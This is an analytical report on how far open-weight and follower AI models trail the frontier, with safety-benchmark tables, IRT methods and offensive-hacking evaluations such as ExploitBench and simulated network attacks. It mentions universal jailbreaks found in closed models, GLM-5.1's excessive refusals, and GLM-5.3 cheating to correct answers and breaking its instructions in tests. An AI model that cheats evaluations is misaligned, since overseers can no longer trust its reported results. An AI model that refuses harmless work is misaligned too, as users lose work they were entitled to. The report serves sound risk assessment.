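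| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Hazardous virology (lower is better) | Attacks on agents (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 84.0 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 99.5 | 68.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 43.9 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 99.5 | not available |
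| GLM-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 98.4 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 100.0 | 90.9 |

Alibaba's Qwen model had the best HELM Safety score, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had the best AIR-Bench score. Part of GLM-5.1's result may come from refusing too much. It scored 0.46 on a component of HELM Safety that measures the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm, while every other model scored at least 0.75. AIR-Bench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a tendency to refuse harmless requests doesn't lower a model's score.

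The followers did much worse on the virology questions, which resemble CAISI's biology test more than the general benchmarks do. But so did Google's Gemini, which scored slightly worse than GLM-5.1. Training models to refuse obviously harmful requests now seems common, but restraint on specialist scientific questions is rare among followers and uneven among frontier labs.

Closed frontier models have other weaknesses. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' owners can still fix these weaknesses for every user, whereas Z.ai can't recall the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have downloaded.

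Chinese law is stricter than American practice in some areas. For example, it requires providers to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The Future of Life Institute found a text watermark in use at Google but none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Labels help people recognize synthetic content, but they don't prevent cyberattacks.

Stricter refusals also hinder defenders. Axios reports that after a breach involving OpenAI's models, the software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests for help. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a defense that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't change its defenses that fast.

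For help with building exploits, there is strong evidence that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have weaker safety regimes, and publishing their weights widened the gap. It is harder to judge whether a follower that keeps its best model closed has a weaker regime. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model, which runs only on a service Alibaba controls, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on both general safety benchmarks and tied with it on virology, although Google has published a safety framework and Alibaba has not.

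## How a diffusion lag is defined and calculated

A diffusion lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a capability level and a follower's model reaching the same level. Estimates for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, range from two to eight months because the result depends on how evaluators define the lag, which tests they choose and how they run them.

### Months behind and points behind

Let F(t) be the highest score that any frontier model had reached by date *t*, and G(t) the highest score that any follower's model had reached. The capability gap on that date, in points, is

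gap(t) = F(t) − G(t)

The diffusion lag is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's score:

lag(t) = t − (first date on which F was at least as high as G(t))

On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the gap is the vertical distance between the two curves and the lag is the horizontal distance.

Data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026 for its Capabilities Index (ECI) show that the gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, it was the best open-weight model, with a score of 148.2. The best frontier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1, so the gap was 6.9 points. The first model to reach K2.5's level had been GPT-5, on August 7, 2025, so the lag was 5.7 months. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, the gap to the best frontier model had grown to 7.6 points. The first model to reach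 K2.6's level had been Gemini 3 Pro, on November 18, 2025, so the lag had shrunk to 5.0 months.

This happens when the frontier speeds up. If the frontier rises at a steady rate of *v* points a month, the lag is roughly the gap divided by *v*. Epoch estimates that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year afterward. A follower that stayed six months behind would therefore have seen its gap widen from 3 points to 7. The gap matters to a customer choosing between two models today, but the lag is more useful to someone preparing defenses.

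The lag grows by a day every day between follower releases. K2.6's lag had reached 6.3 months by May 28, although neither Kimi nor Gemini had changed. The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the average over release days.

Researchers can calculate a diffusion lag only after a follower's model has matched a frontier model, so nobody can yet measure how long followers will take to match the newest frontier model. An average of measured lags also leaves out the capabilities that followers still lack, which may be the hardest to reproduce.

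### Item response theory

A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. Recent models all score near 100% on easy benchmarks, and older models all score near zero on hard ones. Developers also often test their models on different benchmarks. CAISI and Epoch therefore combine many benchmarks using item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

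The simplest version gives each AI model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. With an ability one unit higher it succeeds 73% of the time, and with an ability one unit lower, 27%.

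The evaluator estimates abilities and difficulties from a table of which models solved which tasks, by searching for the values that best fit those results. Suppose model A solves 73% of a set of equally difficult tasks and model B solves 50%. A's ability is then one unit higher than B's. If A solves 50% of a harder set that B hasn't attempted, the difficulty of those tasks equals A's ability, and B should solve about 27% of them.

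CAISI applies this formula to individual tasks. It scales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. To track progress over time, it fits one straight line to the scores of the record-setting American models since o1 and another to the scores of the record-setting Chinese ones.

Epoch applies the formula to whole benchmarks and adds a slope for each one:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

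C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. In Epoch's example, two benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a puzzle test. If a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a steeper slope is better at separating models of similar ability, but only when their ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty.

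Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index used 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to Epoch's overview, and a model needs at least four usable scores to qualify.

Both scales assume that one number can describe a model's general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that this is not strictly true. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predictions were fairly good for benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images. A follower that is nearly level with the frontier in mathematics but far behind in hacking still gets one overall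 lag, which may be wrong for both.

The statistical tools also come from a different setting, human exams. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that models' abilities may form clusters, and that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers than human exams. CAISI's overall scale for GLM-5.2, for example, is based on 35 models. Many of the questions may also add little information. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Kipnis and colleagues used IRT to reduce six benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 questions.

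### Two open models in April 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on April 7, 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 13 days later. In Epoch's data from the end of May, K2.6 scored 151.6 and GLM-5.1 scored 149.9.

K2.6's lag is measured from the release of the first frontier model to score at least 151.6. GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5 Pro (150.2) scored too low, and the first to score high enough was Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Google released it in November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind. For GLM-5.1, the first frontier model with a high enough score was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind.

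K2.6 and GLM-5.1 are only 1.7 points apart, but their lags differ by three months. Epoch's uncertainty intervals, 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6 and 147.6 to 157.1 for GLM-5.1, overlap too much to tell which model is better. With the slopes in Epoch's example, a 1.7-point gap would change the expected score by about 3 percentage points on WeirdML and 6 on ARC-AGI.

GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5. Another 0.3 points would have put it ahead of both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro and reduced its lag to less than five months. The frontier barely moved between August and November 2025, so a tiny difference in score at that level corresponds to more than three months.

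Epoch later refitted the index with more models and test results. It warns that refitting can shift a model's score even when that model has no new results, because the method estimates all model abilities and test difficulties together. The table compares the lags before and after the refit.

| Open-weight model | Score in May | Lag in May (months) | Score in September | Lag in September (months) |
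|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 5.0 | 151.0 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8.0 | 150.9 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not scored | – | 149.2 | 8.5 |

GLM-5.1's score rose by less than a point, but its lag fell by more than three months. A lag calculated from one follower's score is therefore too unstable to show whether followers are catching up or falling further behind. An average over many models or dates is safer, as is a range that reflects the uncertainty in the scores.

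### Why 8 points can be seven months or four

Epoch found that from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points below the frontier. At a rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap equals a lag of 6.9 months. But when Epoch measured the lag directly in time, it got an average of four months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch handles uncertainty. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading frontier model was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly drew a random sample of the benchmark scores and refitted the index. If the open model beat an older frontier model in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch counted the open model as having plausibly caught up. An open model can therefore count as level with a frontier model that is probably better. When Epoch required the open model's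 central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Six months is the better single estimate, and four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

The remaining month may come from uneven progress. Dividing the gap by 14 points a year assumes that the frontier rises in a straight line, but it jumps when labs release new models. On Epoch's trend line, the frontier reaches Kimi K2.6's September score of 151.0 at the end of August 2025. The first model to reach that score, Gemini 3 Pro, came out 11 weeks later. K2.6's lag is 7.6 months measured from the trend line and 5.0 months from Gemini 3 Pro's release.

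Lag estimates based on the trend line are steadier. In the September data, they put GLM-5.1's lag at 7.3 months, close to K2.6's, and V4 Pro's at 9.2 months. However, this method measures the distance to a frontier that did not exist on those dates. It is therefore more suitable for comparing followers with each other than for measuring how long defenders actually had, for which real releases are better.

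The calculation also combines two versions of the scale, because the 8 points come from the May data and the 14 points a year from the September data. GPT-5.5 Pro was 9.4 points above GPT-5 in the May data and 11.7 in the September data. A conversion from points to months should take the point difference and the annual rate from the same fit.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

The largest disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. According to DeepSeek's own report on V4 Pro, released in April 2026, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests and concluded that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three models solved in CAISI's tests, and their overall scores.

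| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
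| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Overall score in points | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and came close in science. It was well behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. A developer can choose which results to publish, so its figures tend to make the lag look too short. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to rule out errors in how it ran the model.

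CAISI's lag figure still depends on which tests it chose and how it weighted them. It gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It listed only one hacking test and one abstract reasoning test for V4 Pro, which did poorly on both. Those two results probably carried about two fifths of the weight, while the three mathematics tests shared one fifth. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 two months later, it listed no abstract reasoning test, so the two assessments are not strictly comparable. GLM-5.2 performed like a frontier model six months older overall, but like one only four months older in hacking.

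Epoch's index supports the longer lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Its September score of 149.2 is just below GPT-5's, which makes the lag 8.5 months. But Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 both scored higher on the index, so V4 Pro was not the best open model in April 2026. CAISI's eight-month estimate is good evidence about V4 Pro, but it probably overstates how far behind the best follower was.

### Contaminated benchmarks

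If test questions or close copies get into a model's training data, its score rises without a matching gain in ability. Developers can also train a model heavily on the kinds of tasks a public benchmark contains. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-model developers optimize more aggressively for public ones. If so, public benchmarks would make the lag look shorter than it is.

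A comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks suggests that the measured lag depends heavily on which type is used. The researchers analyzed each benchmark separately instead of combining them into one scale. They set thresholds, usually every 5 percentage points, and recorded when a closed model and then an open model first crossed each one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, so the lag was 4.3 months for every threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to cross and R1 was the first open one. From about 110 such measurements, the researchers estimated that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

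Contamination may not explain the whole difference. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so open models may have done worse on private tests partly because they reason less well. Contamination may not fully explain CAISI's results for V4 Pro either. V4 Pro did badly on PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, which are not public, and this is consistent with contamination. But it also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

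Some private benchmarks may also favor the frontier labs. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath material, and closed models may have been exposed to ARC-AGI tasks when evaluators sent the tasks through the labs' interfaces. If closed models crossed some thresholds early for this reason, these benchmarks overstate the lag.

Luck can have the same effect, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a slightly lucky run. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early. The researchers also had to judge whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold sooner. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make most of these judgments, then overruled some. Their finding that private tests give longer lags is more reliable than their estimates of the exact number of months.

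### Token limits, prompts and hosting

Evaluators have to limit how much a model can write on each task. CAISI allowed V4 Pro and its rivals a million weighted tokens for each PortBench or hacking task, and half a million for each SWE-Bench Verified task. It counts each output token in full and each input token as a fraction of one. Equal limits are fair in one sense, but they penalize a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer. If followers' models use more tokens than frontier models, tight limits make the lag look too long. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens would get better results than the test suggests.

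Such a limit may have affected Kimi K3's results. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network. It finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. These results don't show how far it would have got with a higher limit. The agencies also based K3's overall hacking score on one benchmark with 41 tasks, so the score had a wider confidence interval than other models' scores.

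Prompts and other settings also affect scores, and evaluators call the effort to find good ones elicitation. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Poor prompts can also lower the scores of frontier labs' models, but evaluators usually have more experience with those models. AISI acknowledged that its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not tune its tests for them.

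An open model's test scores also depend on who runs it. Some evaluators use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the private test questions. A fault in a host's software can lower the scores without anyone noticing, which would make the lag look longer, especially on private benchmarks. CAISI avoids this by running the downloaded weights on its own servers.

Refusals would make the lag look shorter than it is, because a frontier model that refuses a hacking task gets the same score as one that can't do it. CAISI turns off the American models' outer safeguards for capability tests, but the models still have their trained-in refusals, so some of this effect may remain.

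### Models that labs have not released

Epoch dates a capability from the release of the first scored model that has it, but a lab may have had the capability for months by then. Epoch notes that leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which makes its lag estimates too short.

Epoch's list of record-setting models goes from GPT-5.5 Pro in April to Claude Fable 5 in June and omits Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations could use. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview captured 57% of the possible milestones on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Omitting an unreleased model that is better than every released one immediately makes the measured gap too small. It affects the lag only later, when a follower reaches that model's level and the evaluator counts from a public release instead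 of from the date the lab first had the capability.

Followers also hold models back, which partly offsets this. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. An evaluator should use the announcement date to measure how quickly Z.ai caught up, and the date anyone could download the model to measure how long Anthropic's safeguards kept the capability from the public.

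## How long the lag is and whether it can be projected

By most estimates since late 2025, the best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The 177 days are how long Ergo took to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

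The estimated lag tends to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate Epoch AI scale for hacking skills, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks and got just under five months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, covers an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The table lists these figures with the main estimates from Epoch, AISI and CAISI.

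| Source | Date | Comparison | Field | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models that fit on a consumer graphics card and the frontier | General | 12 or less |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | China and the US | General | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Open and closed | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
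| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed | General | 4 |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Open and closed | Average of 18 benchmarks | just under 5 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the US frontier | General | 6 (level with GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the US frontier | Hacking | 4 (level with Claude Opus 4.6) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open and closed | Spatial reasoning | about 7 |
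| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | 2026 | Chinese open models and the US frontier | General | 4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Open and closed | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Open and closed | General | 3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 (Ergo) |

Some of the variation comes from which models count as followers. Every model that set a record on Epoch's index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. But some open-weight models are also American, so a release can shorten the lag of open models without shortening China's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, did this. It scored 128.1 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data, while Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released a month earlier, scored 125.5.

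The consumer-hardware estimate measures a different kind of access. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its 2.8 trillion parameters need far more memory than a home computer has. People who want to run a model on their own machine have to wait for smaller models to reach the same level.

### Differences between fields

AISI tests hacking with short tasks and with longer simulated attacks. Each short task requires a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. To compare models over time, AISI used 70 tasks, ranging from 18 that suit a technically trained beginner to 8 that usually require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

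In the longer test, the model attacks The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. It starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, ending about as far along as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it came out.

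The lag therefore seems longer when a model has to carry out a long plan. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder for every model.

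Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. It ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and was the first open model to top a leaderboard for web development. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

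The agencies also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the last stage, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 flaws. A lag calculated from the overall scores would hide this difference, although control of a computer is far more useful to an attacker than a crash.

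GLM-5.2, by contrast, lagged less in hacking than overall. Its disadvantage also depended on how hard the test was. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one mathematics test and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On PortBench, the program-rewriting test, they scored 42% and 80%. A mathematics test on which every strong model scores close to 100% can't reveal a lag.

Hard new tests can reveal a lag in unexpected places. Epoch AI tested whether models understood photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

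Followers also choose which skills to develop. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 extra practice in hacking, while Moonshot limited K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it.

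K3.1 Pro is nonetheless close to the frontier on related tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis measured 67.2% for K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot does not seem to have inflated its result. If an open model like this one does badly on hacking tests, the reason may be its developer's choice rather than an inability to catch up.

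A lag measured in months also leaves out price, which matters to anyone planning many attacks. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's two figures are the best evidence that the lag is shrinking, because the same institute produced both with similar tests. Open models were 6 to 10 months behind frontier models in hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by July 2026. Barry's October estimate of 6 to 7 months uses a different scale, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

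By contrast, Epoch's estimate of the gap in general ability widened slightly, from three months and about 7 points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points in May 2026. Epoch refitted its index between the two estimates, which could easily account for a change this small.

Dborin showed that a trend on one index can be misleading. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin warned against relying on this projection because the average lag across all 18 benchmarks measured by Artificial Analysis had barely changed, and much of the models' overall improvement had been in coding.

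The straight-line projection looked plausible for a while. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Artificial Analysis then made its index harder, and K3.1 Pro's score fell to 46 or 47. EconoTimes put it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The lag had not reached zero on December 3 itself, when Raschka found the same model three months behind on another index.

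*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole history of the gap should not be judged with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Followers catch up on an old test as the leaders near the maximum score, then appear further behind when a new test measures skills the leaders are still acquiring.

The general lag has therefore probably stayed between three and six months since 2025, with no reliable trend. The hacking lag probably shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but no comparable data series covers the months since.

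### What happens after a jump at the frontier

An average lag is a poor guide to how long followers will take to match a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the first open-weight model to reach its score was Kimi K2.6, released more than eight months later, on April 20, 2026. K2.6's own lag was only five months, however, because it scored higher than GPT-5.

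The wait for an open model to match a given frontier model is always at least as long as the lag of the open model that finally matches it. It can be much longer when open models improve in large steps. At the end of May 2026, no open-weight model had matched Gemini 3 Pro, which was more than six months old.

A sudden improvement at the frontier can lengthen the wait further. Suppose that frontier labs and followers both gain *v* points a month, and the followers are *L* months behind. If the frontier then jumps by an extra *J* points, the followers need

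wait = L + J/v

months to reach the new level. At the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier, *v* is about 1.2. After a jump of 5 points, followers with a four-month lag would need about eight months.

The lag stays at four months only if the followers make a similar jump, for example by adopting the same new method. This roughly happened with reasoning models, when DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

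Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that it could not use its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months to predict whether open models would reproduce those jumps.

### A projection for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Adding a measured lag to that month gives a rough window for when an open-weight model would have the same hacking ability. The table uses only lags that evaluators had measured or that anyone could have calculated by July 2026, before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It excludes Barry's estimate, which would not be a fair input because it comes from measuring GLM-5.3 itself.

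| Lag used | Months | Projected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open and closed, general ability | 3 to 4 | July to August 2026 |
| AISI, hacking, 2026 models | 4 to 7 | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, China and the US, general ability | 7 (range 4 to 14) | November 2026 (August 2026 to June 2027) |
| AISI, hacking, 2025 models | 6 to 10 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Actual wait for an open model to match GPT-5 | 8 | December 2026 |

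AISI's figure for 2026 models is the best starting point because it was recent and measured hacking directly. It gives an arrival window of August to November 2026, though the size of the jump was a reason to expect arrival late in that window or after it.

### GLM-5.3 as a test of the projection

GLM-5.3 appeared in August, at the early end of the window, so the projection was correct if the model is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

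The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own test, and CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the two are close at building exploits. But Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, and the setup can affect the result. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the later one with UK AISI.

Z.ai also described the coding ability of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

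Outside tests support much of the claim about GLM-5.3. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's results were similar. Anthropic has a political reason to stress the danger, but admitting that a rival has nearly caught up is not in its commercial interest. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

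Japan's AI Safety Institute published another evaluation on October 30, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If the same ratio held on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would score more than 43% to 48%. That is above the 41% CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 but could still be well below Mythos Preview.

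The evidence is weaker for longer attacks, since GLM-5.3 failed most of the multi-stage simulations set by the security firm Irregular. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke its instructions in separate tests by Irregular. A correct answer obtained by cheating doesn't show that a model has the skill being tested.

Barry's estimate places GLM-5.3 further from Mythos Preview. If the six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model is level with the frontier of January or February 2026. But CAISI had already judged the weaker GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Open models evidently rate differently on the two scales, possibly because the scales give different weight to exploits and to other hacking skills.

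The projection was therefore about right for building exploits. Within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, anyone could download a model that could build exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview. For hacking as a whole, it was probably too early. The projected window closed at the end of November, and public tests do not show an open-weight model that also matches Mythos Preview on long attacks.

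Even the partial success depended on one company's choices. If Z.ai had not given GLM-5.3 so much practice in hacking, Kimi K3 would probably have been the best open-weight model for hacking at the end of August, and it never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench. A forecast based on an average lag would then have been wrong by months.

The same method gives a second forecast, whose outcome is not yet known. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, so an open-weight model should match it at hacking between October 2026 and January 2027. By Raschka's figures, open models have already matched Fable 5 in general ability. But Axios reported in August that GLM-5.3 was behind Fable 5 on ExploitBench, and Moonshot chose not to have K3.1 Pro compete on hacking.

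### Assumptions behind the projection

Adding a fixed number of months to a release date makes sense only if followers keep pace with the frontier. Suppose the frontier gains *f* points a year and followers gain *g*. With each year that passes, the time followers need to match a new frontier model grows by

12 · (f/g − 1) months

If the frontier gains 14 points a year and followers gain 12, the lag grows by two months every year. Epoch found that the frontier rose in a nearly straight line after September 2024, which helps explain why the lag has been fairly steady. If frontier labs speed up their research with AI and followers can't, dates projected from past lags will be too early.

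Projections also assume that followers can keep learning from frontier models' outputs. Without those outputs, the lag would grow by however many months copying saves. The effect on hacking could be smaller, since Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits even though Mythos Preview was never open to the public.

Chips may matter more in the near future. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and attributes the newer model's gains to much more computing in post-training. In November, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next major model, GLM-5.5, from that month until 2027, and could stretch Moonshot's release gap from six months to a year or longer. If the projections in the table were applied to the next frontier models, delays of that size would make all of them too early.

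Finally, the lag for open-weight models depends on whether companies keep publishing their weights. If Z.ai and Moonshot kept their best models closed, the lag would grow even though the two companies were no further behind the frontier. It could also disappear immediately if a frontier lab published the weights of its best model.

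## Measures that slow the spread or make it safer

A frontier lab controls its accounts, its models' answers and its release dates, so it can hinder followers that train on its outputs. It can do little about published methods or datasets already in circulation. Governments can impose duties on followers, but only on those within their jurisdiction.

### Detecting coordinated collection

Collecting millions of answers from a model leaves a pattern that a lab can look for. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Anthropic uses classifiers to recognize these requests and other tools to find accounts that act together. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic reported that accounts had shared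 payment methods and coordinated timing.

A lab has to link accounts because each one may look ordinary on its own. The collection that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or about 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily match.

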